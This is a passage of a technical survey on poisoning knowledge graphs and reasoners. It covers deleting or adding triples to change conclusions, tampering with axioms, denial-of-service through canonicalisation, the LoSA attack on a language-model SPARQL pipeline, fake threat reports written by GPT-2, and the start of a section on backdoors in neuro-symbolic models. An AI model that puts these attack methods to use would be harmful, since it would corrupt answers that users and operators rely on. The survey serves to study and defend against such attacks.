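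- **Counts.** A rule that flags anyone with at least three foreign accounts is monotonic. A rule that clears anyone with at most two is not, because deleting one account triple can clear a person who has three.
- **Superlatives.** If Ana, born in 1920, is the oldest person in the graph and Ben, born in 1931, is the next oldest, deleting Ana's birth date makes Ben the oldest.

SPARQL supports negation, counting and sorting, so deleting a triple can make a SPARQL engine return a wrong answer instead of no answer. Pokharel, Sharma and colleagues found in *LoSA* (2025) that questions with superlatives were among the most vulnerable to deleted triples.

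### Breaking every derivation

To remove a conclusion from a system of plain Horn rules, an attacker has to break every derivation of it. Suppose the example graph also records the hospital where Ana was born, with the triples (Ana, bornIn, Hospital A) and (Hospital A, locatedIn, France). Her birth in France now has two derivations:

- D₁ = {(Ana, bornIn, Lyon), (Lyon, locatedIn, France)}
- D₂ = {(Ana, bornIn, Hospital A), (Hospital A, locatedIn, France)}

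The attacker needs two deletions, one from each set. The reasoner still concludes that Ana was born in France after the first deletion, but not after the second.

Suppose the graph instead contains (Hospital A, locatedIn, Lyon). There are still two derivations, but both depend on (Lyon, locatedIn, France), so deleting that triple breaks both. Extra evidence protects a conclusion only if it doesn't depend on the same triples as the old evidence.

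Reiter solved the general form of this problem while studying faulty devices. He starts by assuming that every component works, which contradicts the observed behaviour if the device is faulty. A conflict set is a set of components that cannot all be working. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components that, if assumed faulty, removes the contradiction. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets. A hitting set contains at least one member of every set in a collection, and it is minimal if removing any member would leave some set with no member in it.

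Reiter's example is a small adding circuit with five logic gates that gives two wrong outputs. Given these outputs, gates X1 and X2 cannot both be working, and gates X1, A2 and O1 cannot all be working. The minimal hitting sets of these two conflicts are {X1}, {X2, A2} and {X2, O1}, which are his three diagnoses.

An attacker can use the same method by treating triples as components. Suppose the attacker takes "Ana was not born in France" as the observation to explain. Every derivation of her French birth contradicts it and so becomes a conflict set. The diagnoses are then the minimal deletions that remove the conclusion. With the hospital in Lyon, they are:

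- (Lyon, locatedIn, France)
- (Ana, bornIn, Lyon) and (Ana, bornIn, Hospital A)
- (Ana, bornIn, Lyon) and (Hospital A, locatedIn, Lyon)

All three sets of deletions are minimal, because none contains an unnecessary deletion, but only one is the smallest. *Query-Answer Causality in Databases* (2015) defines the two versions of the problem separately. Its companion, *Causes for Query Answers from Databases, Datalog Abduction and View-Updates* (2016), shows that the causes of an answer correspond to the minimal deletions that remove it. A tool that explains an answer by listing its causes would therefore also show an attacker what to delete.

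### When is the smallest deletion easy to find?

For the birthplace rule, the smallest set of deletions is easy to find. Each derivation of Ana's birth in France is a path that leaves Ana by a bornIn triple and reaches France through locatedIn triples. Cutting every such path with the fewest deletions is the minimum cut problem, which standard algorithms solve in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the graph's size. The minimum number of deletions equals the largest number of these paths that can be chosen so that no two share a triple.

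Other queries are harder. *A Characterization of the Complexity of Resilience and Responsibility* (Freire, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2015) defines the resilience of a query as the smallest number of facts whose deletion makes the query false. The paper shows that, for conjunctive queries that use each relation only once, computing resilience is either possible in polynomial time or NP-complete, depending on the query. NP-complete means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

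The difference depends on a structure called a triad. It consists of three conditions in which any two are connected through shared variables that don't occur in the remaining one. Consider a query for conflicts of interest, in which X is an auditor, Y a company that employs X, and Z a customer that X audits:

worksFor(X, Y) ∧ supplies(Y, Z) ∧ auditedBy(Z, X)

The first two conditions share Y, which does not appear in the third. The other two pairs share Z and X in the same way, so the query contains a triad. An attacker who wants to hide every conflict of interest in the graph with the fewest deletions therefore faces an NP-complete problem.

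Freire and colleagues prove this by encoding logical puzzles as graphs. Each true-or-false variable becomes a ring of triangles, where each triangle is one match of the query. Only two of the smallest possible sets of edge deletions break every triangle in a ring, and these represent "true" and "false". Each clause of the puzzle becomes one more triangle, made from edges of three different rings. The deletions chosen in the rings also break this triangle exactly when the values they represent satisfy the clause. An algorithm that always found the smallest set of deletions could therefore solve any such puzzle.

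Small changes to the query can make the problem easy. If the attacker cares about only one auditor, X is a constant, and the triad disappears. Requiring X to hold a licence also helps the attacker, because deleting one licence triple then breaks every match for that auditor. The attacker therefore never needs to delete a worksFor or auditedBy triple.

This shortcut fails if licences are harder to delete than other triples, for instance because an official register supplies them. *A Unified Approach for Resilience and Causal Responsibility with Integer Linear Programming* (Makhija and Gatterbauer, 2022) analyses databases with duplicate facts, where deleting a fact means deleting all its copies. *Resilience for Regular Path Queries* (Amarilli, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2024) weights each deletion by the number of copies. With such weights, every triad makes the problem NP-complete, including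 the one in the query about licensed auditors.

| Query the attacker wants to make false | Finding the smallest deletion |
|---|---|
| Was Ana born in France? | Polynomial (minimum cut) |
| Does a given auditor have a conflict of interest? | Polynomial |
| Does any auditor have one? | NP-complete |
| Does any licensed auditor have one? | Polynomial; NP-complete if deletion costs vary |
| Does anyone manage a person who manages someone else? | NP-complete |

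The last query is hard for a different reason, because it uses the same relation twice. Amarilli and colleagues show that repeating a relation makes any query for a path of fixed length NP-hard. A search for a path of any length between marked start and end points is easier, because it is again a minimum cut problem, even though the path may use one relation thousands of times.

The classification is incomplete for queries that repeat a relation. *New Results for the Complexity of Resilience for Binary Conjunctive Queries* (2019) shows that triads still make the problem NP-complete for these queries and identifies a new structure that also makes it hard. *The Complexity of Resilience for Digraph Queries* (2026) studies queries that use a single relation, where the attacker removes edges from a directed graph.

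### Why hardness protects little

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and an attacker rarely needs the smallest possible deletion. Makhija and Gatterbauer write the problem as an integer linear program, which standard software can solve:

minimise Σ xₜ, subject to Σ_{t ∈ D} xₜ ≥ 1 for every derivation D

Here xₜ is 1 if the attacker deletes triple t and 0 otherwise. Suppose a conclusion has three derivations, {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}. No single deletion breaks all three, so the smallest solution deletes two triples, even though every two derivations share a triple.

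The problem becomes much easier to solve if the variables can be fractions, but the answer may be wrong. In this example, setting all three to ½ satisfies every constraint with a total of 1.5, which is below the correct answer of 2. Makhija and Gatterbauer prove that no such gap arises for any query then known to be easy, and that ordinary solvers therefore handle those queries in polynomial time. For hard queries, an attacker can delete every triple whose fraction is at least 1/m, where m is the number of conditions in the query. This breaks all the derivations with at most m times the minimum number of deletions.

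In their experiments, the approximations were usually much better than that guarantee. On one hard query, the time to find the exact answer rose steeply as the database grew, but the approximations were at worst 1.1 to 1.6 times the optimum. Makhija and Gatterbauer also tested the related task of finding the fewest deletions that make one chosen fact decisive, using a cycle of five business relations on benchmark data about customers and orders. This task is NP-complete for such a query, but the solving time still grew polynomially because most facts in this data could join with only one other. For more complicated queries, they found it difficult even to generate random data on which the solving time grew exponentially.

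### Deleting one conclusion without losing others

The smallest deletion can be more noticeable than a larger one. In the example with the hospital in Lyon, deleting (Lyon, locatedIn, France) takes one edit, but it also removes the conclusion that everyone else born in Lyon was born in France. Deleting both of Ana's bornIn triples takes two edits but affects only Ana.

Database researchers know this choice as deletion propagation. A view is the stored or computed result of a query, and the task is to remove one row from it by deleting source facts. Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2002), in *On Propagation of Deletions and Annotations Through Views*, distinguish two goals: deleting as few source facts as possible, and losing as few other rows of the view as possible. One of their examples concerns access to files, and as a rule it would read:

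memberOf(U, G) ∧ shares(G, F) → canRead(U, F)

Suppose Ana belongs to the groups Finance and Audit, which both share the file Budget, and an attacker wants to lock her out of that file alone. The attacker can remove either Ana or the file from each group. Removing Ana from Finance also cuts off her access to every other Finance file that she cannot reach through Audit. Removing the file from Finance locks out every Finance member who has no other way to access it.

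The smallest deletion is easy to find here because the attacker needs exactly one edit for each group that links Ana to the file. But Buneman and colleagues prove that deciding whether some deletion removes the chosen row and nothing else is NP-hard, even with only two relations. The choices for different groups interact because whether a permission survives may depend on several of them. The birthplace example is simpler because each town lies in one country, and Buneman and colleagues note that constraints of this type make the problem solvable in polynomial time.

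### Adding facts to force a conclusion

An attacker who adds facts works backwards from the conclusion. This is abduction, which Betz and colleagues used to find existing triples that explain a prediction. Here, the attacker looks for missing ones:

find a small set Δ such that G ∪ Δ, together with the rules, entails the goal

Suppose an attacker's goal is (Ana, bornIn, Spain) and the graph already contains (Madrid, locatedIn, Spain). The attacker needs only one addition, but which one they choose determines who else is affected.

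| Added triple | People who now count as born in Spain |
|---|---|
| (Ana, bornIn, Spain) | Ana |
| (Ana, bornIn, Madrid) | Ana |
| (Lyon, locatedIn, Spain) | Everyone born in Lyon |
| (France, locatedIn, Spain) | Everyone born in France |

The simplest attack is to assert the goal directly. An attacker who cannot write the target relation can instead add facts from which the rules derive it. For example, the system computes canRead above, so the attacker cannot enter it by hand, but adding one memberOf triple gives them access to all of a group's files.

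Finding which facts to add can also be hard in general. According to *Annotation Propagation Revisited For Key Preserving Views*, it is NP-hard to find the fewest source changes, or those with the fewest side effects, that insert one chosen row into a view built by selecting, joining and projecting tables. However, an attacker can easily trigger a single short rule. If the rule has m conditions, this takes at most m new triples, and usually fewer because the graph already satisfies some of the conditions.

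In exact reasoning, the effect of a false triple does not depend on how many true ones surround it. In the earlier TransE calculation, one false triple moved an entity by 1.0 against a single true triple, but it would move it by only 0.02 against 99. An exact reasoner concludes in both cases that people born in Lyon were born in Spain. It also still concludes that they were born in France, whereas promoting Spain in an embedding's ranking can displace the true answer. Because the reasoner returns both countries, a careful user may notice that something is wrong.

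*Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2021) demonstrates an attack that adds false information to a cybersecurity knowledge graph. The attack used GPT-2, a language model far weaker than current ones, to write false threat reports. Adding information from these reports to the graph led to incorrect reasoning outputs. Professional threat hunters were as likely to accept the false reports as the genuine ones, so expert review of the source text would not have stopped the attack.

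### Changing the rules

A derivation uses rules as well as triples, so an attacker with write access to the rules can also break it by deleting a rule it uses. Every derivation of Ana's birth in France uses the birthplace rule, so deleting that rule breaks them all, however many independent triples support the conclusion. The system can then conclude that Ana was born in France only if the graph stores that fact directly.

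Subtler edits change a rule's conditions. Suppose the file-access rule also requires the user to have security clearance. Dropping that condition gives every group member access, while the old permissions remain and nothing appears broken. Adding a condition can only remove permissions.

Ontology axioms, the general statements about classes and relations, can do even more damage. Suppose an attacker declares locatedIn symmetric. From (Marseille, locatedIn, France), the reasoner derives (France, locatedIn, Marseille). Since Ana was born in France, it then uses the birthplace rule to derive that she was born in Marseille and every other place in France. If France is located in Europe, it also derives that she was born in every place in Europe. DistMult also treats locatedIn as symmetric but still gives useful rankings because it only compares scores, whereas an exact reasoner accepts every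 fact that follows from the axiom as true.

An attacker does not always need more access to tamper with axioms than with facts. In OWL, the standard ontology language for the web, people usually store axioms as triples, such as one that declares locatedIn a symmetric relation. If a reasoner reads facts and axioms from the same graph, anyone who can add a triple can also add axioms. An attacker could also use the OWL relation sameAs, which declares that two names refer to the same thing. Adding (Lyon, sameAs, Osaka) makes the reasoner apply every fact about either city to both.

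These effects follow from the definitions, so they don't need experimental confirmation. It is still unknown how often an attacker could make such a change in a deployed system without somebody noticing the many strange conclusions.

### Contradictions and repairs

Plain Horn rules cannot produce a contradiction, because they contain no way to state that something is false. A place in both France and Spain is odd but not inconsistent. This changes if the ontology also states that nothing is located in both countries. In classical logic, a contradiction then entails every statement whatsoever:

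1. Lyon is in Spain, according to the added triple.
2. Lyon is not in Spain, because it is in France and nothing is in both.
3. From step 1, it follows that Lyon is in Spain or Ben owns the Moon.
4. From steps 2 and 3, Ben owns the Moon.

Any other sentence could replace the one about the Moon, so a single false triple can make all the reasoner's answers worthless, including those about entities unrelated to Lyon. In practice, ontology reasoners usually check for inconsistency, report it and stop, which means the attacker shuts the system down instead of corrupting its answers.

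The outcome depends on how the ontology expresses the constraint. Suppose it states that each place has at most one country, and an attacker adds Spain as Lyon's country alongside France. OWL allows different names to refer to the same thing, so unless another axiom states that France and Spain are distinct, the reasoner finds no contradiction and concludes that they are the same country.

One way to handle a contradiction is to keep reasoning with the consistent parts of the graph. A repair is a version of the graph with just enough facts deleted to make it consistent, so restoring any deleted fact would bring back a contradiction. This is Reiter's idea of retracting a minimal set of assumptions, applied to stored facts. A graph can have several repairs, and the most common cautious approach accepts only the conclusions that follow from all of them.

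In the example, one repair drops (Lyon, locatedIn, Spain) and another drops (Lyon, locatedIn, France). Ana's birth in Lyon follows from both repairs, so the cautious reasoner still concludes it, and it no longer concludes that Ben owns the Moon. But it also stops concluding that Ana was born in France, because that follows from only one repair. Repairs therefore limit the damage but make the reasoning non-monotonic, so an attacker who can only add triples can now remove a true conclusion by adding a fact that contradicts one of its premises.

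Repairing a contradictory graph with the fewest deletions can remove a true triple and keep false ones. Suppose the graph correctly classifies Lyon as a city, and the ontology states that only people marry or have employers and that no person is a city. The attacker adds (Lyon, marriedTo, Ben) and (Lyon, employedBy, Acme). Each contradicts the true classification, but they don't contradict each other. Restoring consistency takes one deletion if the true triple is removed and two if the false ones are. A reasoner that prefers the fewest deletions will therefore conclude that Lyon is not a city.

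Repairs can also take a lot of computation. If an attacker creates n separate conflicts between pairs of triples, the graph has 2ⁿ repairs, which is more than a billion for n = 30. Practical methods avoid listing every repair when they can, but for some ontologies and queries no efficient method is known.

### Exhausting the reasoner

An attacker can also try to keep the system from finishing. The clearest documented case involves canonicalisation, a preparatory step that puts a graph into a standard form so that programs can compare or digitally sign it. The program has to consistently label any blank nodes, which are nodes without names of their own. *RDF Dataset Canonicalization* (2024), from the web standards organisation W3C, describes an algorithm for this and warns that attackers can construct "poison" datasets that take a very long time to process.

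The difficulty arises when many blank nodes look alike. To choose between them, the algorithm tries them in every possible order, abandoning an order once it is clearly worse than one already found. Ten such nodes have 3,628,800 orders, and twenty have more than 10¹⁸. W3C expects software to abort on such inputs by default.

In a message to a W3C mailing list, Manu Sporny wrote that if a program has no limit, an attacker can keep submitting poisoned graphs until the service fails. He called this among the first attacks he would try. *RDF.Canonicalization*, the documentation for the RDF.ex software library, gives a default limit of 50 calls per blank node to the computationally intensive part of the algorithm, and states that such graphs never occur in practice unless an attacker makes them.

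The way reasoners work makes similar attacks on them possible. Suppose the relation "precedes" is transitive, meaning that if X precedes Z and Z precedes Y, then X precedes Y. An attacker finds or creates two chains of 5,000 entities each and adds one triple that joins the end of the first to the start of the second. Every entity in the first chain now precedes every entity in the second, so a program that materialises its conclusions must add 25 million triples. The program will eventually finish, because the rule is a plain Horn rule.

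A symbolic reasoner may never finish if its rules introduce new entities. For example, if a rule says that every person has a parent who is also a person, a simple reasoner will create a parent for Ana, a parent for that parent, and so on without end. Many reasoners restrict or block such rules, but a system that accepts rules from outside has to check them first.

Aborting is adequate if the harmful input arrives as a separate file, because the system can reject that file and carry on. Once the attacker's triples are part of a shared graph, aborting achieves the attacker's goal by leaving every user without an answer.

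### Errors in translation

Few people write SPARQL or logical formulas, so many pipelines use a language model or a similar program to translate users' questions into them. The reasoner cannot detect a translation mistake, because it receives a well-formed query and answers that query correctly.

An example in *LoSA* shows how easily such a mistake arises. For the question "Who is the daughter of the person who discovered Radium?", Pokharel and colleagues print a query that returns everyone recorded as a child of the discoverer. The query doesn't require the child to be female, so it would return a son as a daughter. The first condition also appears to be reversed because, read literally, it matches someone whom radium discovered. If the graph stores the relation from the discoverer to radium, the query finds nothing.

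Other translation mistakes change the query's logic. Suppose a buyer asks whether all of Acme's suppliers passed an audit, and the translator produces a query that checks whether any of them did. One supplier with a genuine pass is then enough for a "yes", and an attacker who controls the other suppliers doesn't have to falsify anything. Even with a correct translation, an attacker could get a "yes" by deleting every supplier triple, because "all suppliers passed" is true in logic when there are no suppliers.

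One way an attacker might cause a mistranslation is by influencing the wording of the question. Kumar and Mishra's reworded questions misled the retrieval step of a learned system, but their result does not show how often rewording would mislead a translator that writes SPARQL.

The other way is to change the graph. A translator has to match each name in a question to an entity, usually by using the labels stored in the graph. An attacker could add a new entity, label it "Lyon" and place it in Japan. If the translator picks this entity for a question about which country Lyon is in, the reasoner will answer Japan, even though every triple about the real Lyon is still correct.

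## Do rule-based and query-based systems withstand poisoning better in experiments?

Experiments so far don't show that rules or queries give a system general protection against poisoning. In an early side-by-side test from 2024, deletions did the most damage to one rule learner but left another unharmed on one of the two graphs. An attack on a system that answers questions through SPARQL changed or emptied most of the answers it targeted. Neither study compared an embedding with an exact reasoner on the same task, and the studies that make this comparison use random errors instead of deliberate attacks.

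### Seven methods on the same poisoned graphs

Zhao and colleagues ran the 2024 test on FB15k-237 and WN18RR, with an attacker who could see only the graph. They poisoned each graph, retrained seven methods on it and measured link prediction on unchanged test triples. The methods were three embedding models (TransE, DistMult and ComplEx), two graph neural networks (R-GCN and CompGCN) and two rule learners (RNNLogic and NCRL).

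The attack first runs NCRL on the graph. NCRL samples paths between entities and uses a neural network to condense each path's sequence of relations into a single relation. The network's attention score serves as the resulting rule's confidence. The attacker keeps the 50 most confident rules for each relation and finds the stored triples that these rules also derive. Each such triple's importance score is the mean or maximum confidence of the rules that derive it. For example, if the graph stores (Ana, bornIn, France), and rules with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 both derive it, its score using the maximum is 0.9. The attacker deletes the triples with the highest scores.

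These deletions remove the evidence a rule learner learns from. If the graph contains 90 of the birthplace rule's 100 conclusions, deleting 60 of those 90 triples lowers the rule's confidence from 0.9 to 0.3. An exact reasoner that is given the rule would derive the 60 triples again, as long as the graph still contains each person's city and the city's country.

To choose additions, the attacker takes the ten least confident rules for each relation and makes them worse by replacing one relation in the rule's conditions. A random replacement would often produce a rule that matches nothing. If hasJob replaces locatedIn in the birthplace rule, for example, the rule needs something that is both a place and a person. The attacker therefore picks the relation that most often occurs with the old one:

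correlation(r → r′) = entities that have both r and r′ / entities that have r

Many people with a birthplace also have a place of study, so studiedIn might replace bornIn. The corrupted rule then concludes that people were born in the country where they studied, and the attacker adds a sample of these conclusions to the graph. On WN18RR, additions from rules with correlated replacements lowered DistMult's MRR to 24.4%, whereas those from rules with random replacements left it at 39.9%, about the same as without an attack.

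The table shows Hits@10 in percent when the attacker deletes or adds triples amounting to 10% of the training set (about 8,700 on WN18RR and 27,200 on FB15k-237).

| Method | WN18RR, clean | Deletion | Addition | FB15k-237, clean | Deletion | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 49.90 | 42.39 | 43.17 | 48.20 | 44.76 | 42.25 |
| DistMult | 52.94 | 44.94 | 47.65 | 40.40 | 37.45 | 38.26 |
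| ComplEx | 55.82 | 47.42 | 52.41 | 43.04 | 40.15 | 41.27 |
| R-GCN | 42.49 | 35.53 | 42.69 | 42.68 | 39.65 | 40.34 |
| CompGCN | 53.80 | 44.31 | 52.86 | 53.30 | 49.22 | 53.03 |
| RNNLogic | 52.49 | 36.34 | 42.73 | 48.52 | 38.09 | 47.46 |
| NCRL | 60.91 | 61.07 | 43.65 | 54.12 | 48.43 | 49.16 |

The two rule learners behave so differently that their average means little. On WN18RR, RNNLogic lost 31% of its Hits@10 to deletion, twice the 15% that each embedding lost, while NCRL lost nothing. Zhao and colleagues average the results by type of method and conclude that rule-based methods generally resist deletion best on this graph. At a budget of 10%, however, the rule learners keep 85% of their Hits@10 on average, the same as the embeddings.

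Additions reversed the order of the two when measured by Hits@10. On WN18RR, NCRL lost 28% of its Hits@10 and RNNLogic lost 19%, compared with 6% to 13% for the embeddings. Zhao and colleagues found that NCRL had learned false rules with high confidence for some relations, such as the one linking a word to a more general word. But the same additions reduced MRR more for three of the embeddings than for either rule learner. DistMult lost 38%, ComplEx 26% and TransE 24%, compared with 21% for NCRL and 15% for RNNLogic. The false triples pushed many of the embeddings' correct answers down within the top ten, which lowers MRR but not Hits@10.

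On WN18RR, additions hardly affected the graph neural networks. The networks were slightly more sensitive to deletions than the embeddings were, with performance losses of 16% and 18%, and R-GCN's performance fell sharply as the attacker deleted more triples. Zhao and colleagues infer that these networks need a dense graph to learn useful patterns. Their resistance to additions is less certain, because the attack may have chosen triples that were unsuitable for them. On FB15k-237, random additions lowered R-GCN to 39.79, slightly further than rule-based additions did.

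Random edits also account for part of the damage to the rule learners. On WN18RR, RNNLogic lost 16 points to the deletion attack and 6 to random deletion. NCRL lost 17 points to the addition attack on the same dataset and 8 to random additions. On FB15k-237, it lost 5 points to the addition attack and more than 4 to random additions. Random deletion raised NCRL's Hits@10 on WN18RR by 2 points. Differences of about 2 points are hard to interpret because the study gives one figure per setting and does not report how much results vary between runs.

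### When the attacker and the victim learn the same rules

The attack uses NCRL to choose the triples, and NCRL is also one of the models attacked, so the attack could be unusually well suited to it. Zhao and colleagues partly check this by repeating the attack with rules from RNNLogic. The table shows NCRL's resulting Hits@10.

| Attack on NCRL | Clean | Rules from NCRL | Rules from RNNLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
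| WN18RR, deletion | 60.91 | 61.07 | 63.24 |
| WN18RR, addition | 60.91 | 43.65 | 48.02 |
| FB15k-237, deletion | 54.12 | 48.43 | 56.11 |
| FB15k-237, addition | 54.12 | 49.16 | 47.94 |

The overlap explains the damage from deletion on FB15k-237, since that damage disappears when the rules come from RNNLogic. It explains only about a quarter of the damage from addition on WN18RR, and none on FB15k-237, where the attack did slightly more damage with the other learner's rules. RNNLogic's Hits@10 on WN18RR fell to about 36% under deletion whichever learner supplied the rules, so such an overlap does not explain its weakness to deletion either.

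A more serious limit is that both rule-based victims learn their rules from the poisoned triples. The test therefore provides little evidence about systems whose rules come from an expert or a standard. Such a system might undo many of the deletions, as the birthplace example shows. The additions could harm it more, because in exact reasoning true triples do not dilute the effect of a false one. Zhao and colleagues did not test such a system, so it is unknown which effect would be larger.

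Later attack studies have not extended the comparison. Li and colleagues attacked four embedding models but no rule-based system. They left out Zhao and colleagues' attack because it is untargeted and its code was not public.

### Deleting the triples behind a SPARQL answer

An attack called LoSA (local structural attack) tests an exact query engine as part of a whole pipeline. Pokharel and colleagues published it in November 2025 and describe it as the first attack on question-answering systems that use SPARQL. The victim, MST5, uses a language model to translate a question into a SPARQL query and then runs the query on DBpedia or Wikidata. The attack has four steps:

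1. Translate the target question into SPARQL and run the query to get the correct answer.
2. Collect the triples that contain the answer and whose relation appears in the query, drawing a random sample if there are too many (more than 200, for instance).
3. Delete the first k of these triples.
4. Ask again and compare the answers.

The attacker needs no access to the translator's parameters and cannot add anything. Pokharel and colleagues started with 486 questions and kept 208, after dropping 216 that had no valid query and answer and 62 whose answers were values such as dates or numbers. They count an attack as successful only if the new answer is different and not empty. The table shows the success rate in percent.

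| Triples deleted per question | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 30.9 | 31.1 | 33.3 | 25.6 | 23.1 |
| Wikidata | 9.8 | 5.6 | 11.4 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

The paper's text also gives the best DBpedia result as 33.7%, which would be 70 of the 208 questions. Most of the other percentages don't match a whole number of questions out of 208, so the totals may have varied between settings.

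If empty answers count as successes, the rates rise to about 70% on DBpedia and 60% on Wikidata. More than half of the disrupted questions on DBpedia, and about four fifths of those on Wikidata, therefore ended with no answer. The success rate falls after seven deletions because further deletions turn some wrong answers into empty ones, which do not count as successes under the original measure.

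The attack had almost no effect on other questions. With seven deletions, the system's F1 score on them was 0.978 out of 1, so the attack cannot have lowered it by more than about 0.02. Measures of how central each entity is in the graph also barely changed. Seven deletions are a tiny fraction of the 1.3 billion triples in DBpedia or the 15 billion in Wikidata, and an operator who monitored average accuracy would be unlikely to notice them.

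LoSA's results probably understate how easily an attacker can disrupt a query engine. LoSA deletes the first triples in its list without checking which ones the answer depends on. An attacker who broke every derivation of the answer would be certain to remove it. For the 30% to 40% of questions that kept their answers, LoSA may have deleted the wrong triples, or removing the answer may have required more deletions than the budget allowed.

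Pokharel and colleagues attribute the difference between the two graphs to structure, such as Wikidata's greater redundancy, but do not test this explanation. They also test only one question-answering system.

### Empty answers and wrong ones

A query without negation, counting or superlatives is monotonic, so deleting triples can remove answers but never add new ones. If the question is "Where was Ana born?" and the graph stores only (Ana, bornIn, Lyon), deleting that triple leaves no answers, and no deletion can make the engine return a different city, such as Osaka.

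"Which is the longest river in France?" works differently. The query first lists the rivers with their lengths and then keeps the longest. Suppose the graph contains three of them:

| River | Length |
|---|---|
| Loire | 1,006 km |
| Seine | 777 km |
| Garonne | 529 km |

If an attacker deletes the length of the Loire, the list of rivers with known lengths becomes shorter, as monotonicity requires. But the Seine is now at the top, so the engine wrongly returns it as the longest, and the form of the answer doesn't show that anything is missing. To make the engine return the Garonne, the attacker would have to remove the Seine from the list as well. An attacker who only deletes can therefore promote a chosen false answer by making at least one deletion for each river above it.

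This fits the finding that questions with superlatives, such as "longest" or "oldest", were among the most vulnerable to LoSA. Pokharel and colleagues also include in this group questions that combine several conditions, such as which films a given director made with a given actor. A query for these films is monotonic, so deleting triples can remove films from the answer but cannot add false ones. The attack may have removed only some of the correct answers. If the engine returns two of three correct films, the attack counts as a success because the answer has changed and is not empty. The system may also have translated the question differently the second time. This could happen if the system answered the question again, as the paper's description says, but not if it reran the original query, as the paper's algorithm does. Without a breakdown by question type, it is impossible to tell how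 many of the successes on DBpedia were false answers and how many were incomplete.

Pokharel and colleagues interpret the failures as a sign of the system's limited capacity for structured reasoning. The definition of SPARQL suggests more simply that the engine correctly returned whatever the altered graph contained.

Empty answers are easier to notice than wrong ones. The system in *The benefits of query-based KGQA systems for complex and temporal questions* (2025) treats an empty result as an error, discards the query and reports that it cannot generate an accurate one. This prevents a misleading answer, but the message attributes the failure to translating the question into a query, so a user would have no reason to suspect that someone had deleted a triple.

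Ordinary gaps in a graph also look the same as an attack, so an operator who regularly sees failures caused by gaps could easily mistake a deliberate deletion for another gap. *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (2026) examines 15 failed translations into SPARQL and attributes half of the verified errors to information missing from Wikidata. In one case, the system found the right book, *Writers & Lovers*, but Wikidata did not record its publisher. In another, Wikidata recorded that John Prine had won a Grammy but not for which album.

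### Why the percentages cannot be compared

The 33% success rate on DBpedia and the 15% that TransE lost on WN18RR measure different things, so comparing them does not show that querying is the more fragile method.

| | Zhao and colleagues | LoSA |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's aim | Lower performance on unknown test triples | Change the answer to one known question |
| Edits | Thousands of triples, 10% of the training set | Up to 11 triples per question |
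| Retraining after the attack | Yes | No |
| Percentage reported | Relative fall in Hits@10 | Share of questions with a different answer |

Suppose an attack moved every correct answer in an embedding model's rankings from first place to second. A user who reads only the top answer would always get a wrong one, so the attack would have a 100% success rate by LoSA's definition, but Hits@10 would not fall. SPARQL usually returns an unranked set of answers, so Hits@10 cannot be calculated for it.

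The tasks also differ, since link prediction involves finding triples that the graph does not contain, whereas most of LoSA's questions have answers that are already in the graph. A SPARQL engine without rules would score close to zero on the link prediction test even before an attack. A fair comparison would need to test both systems on the same graph, questions and edits, and score the answers they return.

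### Comparisons with random errors

Two later studies come closer to this design, though they use simulated errors. In *NGDBench*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) corrupted graphs about finance, social networks and biomedicine. By default, they removed 10% of the edges, added 15% false ones and altered many labels and values. Language models then translated plain-English questions into Cypher, a query language for graph databases. As a control, the researchers also ran the correct Cypher query on the corrupted graph. They compared both sets of results with the answers that the correct queries gave on the clean graph.

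The table shows F1 for questions that ask for a list. The last column gives the median relative error for questions that ask for a number, such as a sum or an average.

| Graph | Correct query | Best translated query | Numerical error, correct query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0.471 | 0.456 | 3.9% |
| Social network | 0.911 | 0.571 | 35.5% |
| Biomedicine | 0.790 | 0.537 | 20.3% |

Running the correct query isolates the harm done by bad data, since neither the query nor the engine makes a mistake. Bad data caused nearly all the loss on the finance graph, while faulty translation did more harm on the social network. Scores fell most for list questions on the finance graph and for numerical questions on the social network, so neither type is consistently safer. The scores also depend on how many of the questions concern corrupted parts of the graph, a number the benchmark's users can set.

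Li, Gao and colleagues also tested a simple form of GraphRAG that gives a language model the 15 triples most similar to the question. Its F1 on list questions was at most 0.004, mainly because 15 triples rarely contain a complete list. It was competitive with the translated queries on yes-or-no questions. The low list scores therefore result from limited retrieval and are weak evidence about how well the method tolerates errors.

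*Neural Reasoning for Robust Instance Retrieval in SHOIQ* (Kamdem Teyou, Friedrichs and colleagues, 2025) directly compared ontology reasoners with an embedding. The task was to list everything that fits a description, such as all people with at least two children. The paper's program, EBR, uses an embedding to decide whether each basic fact is true, then combines the results with exact set operations. With ComplEx vectors of 128 numbers, its answers matched those of the exact reasoners almost perfectly on clean data. Performance depended heavily on the embedding. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, EBR never scored above 0.2 with TransE and never reached 0.4 with DistMult.

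The researchers then added random false statements, equal to 1% or 2% of the data on three of the larger datasets. Pellet and three other standard reasoners stopped working on most of the noisy datasets because the false statements contradicted the ontology. EBR and two simpler symbolic programs kept working. EBR usually had the best results, but one of the simpler programs, the Fast Instance Checker, did slightly better on one dataset. In another test on contradictory data, four learning programs used each reasoner to find descriptions that fit given examples. On a dataset about cancer-causing chemicals, all four reached an F1 of 1.00 with EBR, compared with 0.93 to 0.99 with the Fast Instance Checker. On a historical dataset, F1 was higher with EBR for two of the learning programs (0.55 against 0.49) and lower for the other two (0.36 against 0.49).

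Some symbolic programs stopped and others continued, so the difference is how they handle contradictions. When Kamdem Teyou and colleagues removed statements instead of adding them, the standard reasoners kept working. EBR usually matched or outperformed them, especially when much of the data was missing, but every program got worse.

Random errors are a poor substitute for an attacker when testing either system. Tests with random errors overstate how much false data it takes to stop a reasoner like Pellet, because an attacker who knows the ontology can do it with a single contradictory statement. They also overstate the embedding's robustness, because scattered false statements rarely support one another, whereas an attacker would concentrate them on one entity or answer.

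## Does a symbolic layer protect the neural model that feeds it?

Many reasoning pipelines get their facts from a neural network, and an attacker can poison that network without changing any rule or stored triple. The rules protect the system only to the extent that they exclude the answer the attacker wants. Corallo, Conti and colleagues tested this in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026), using a neuro-symbolic model in which a network supplies symbols to a logical program. The program completely blocked impossible answers but gave little protection against answers it could derive in most situations.

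### How DeepProbLog joins a network to a program

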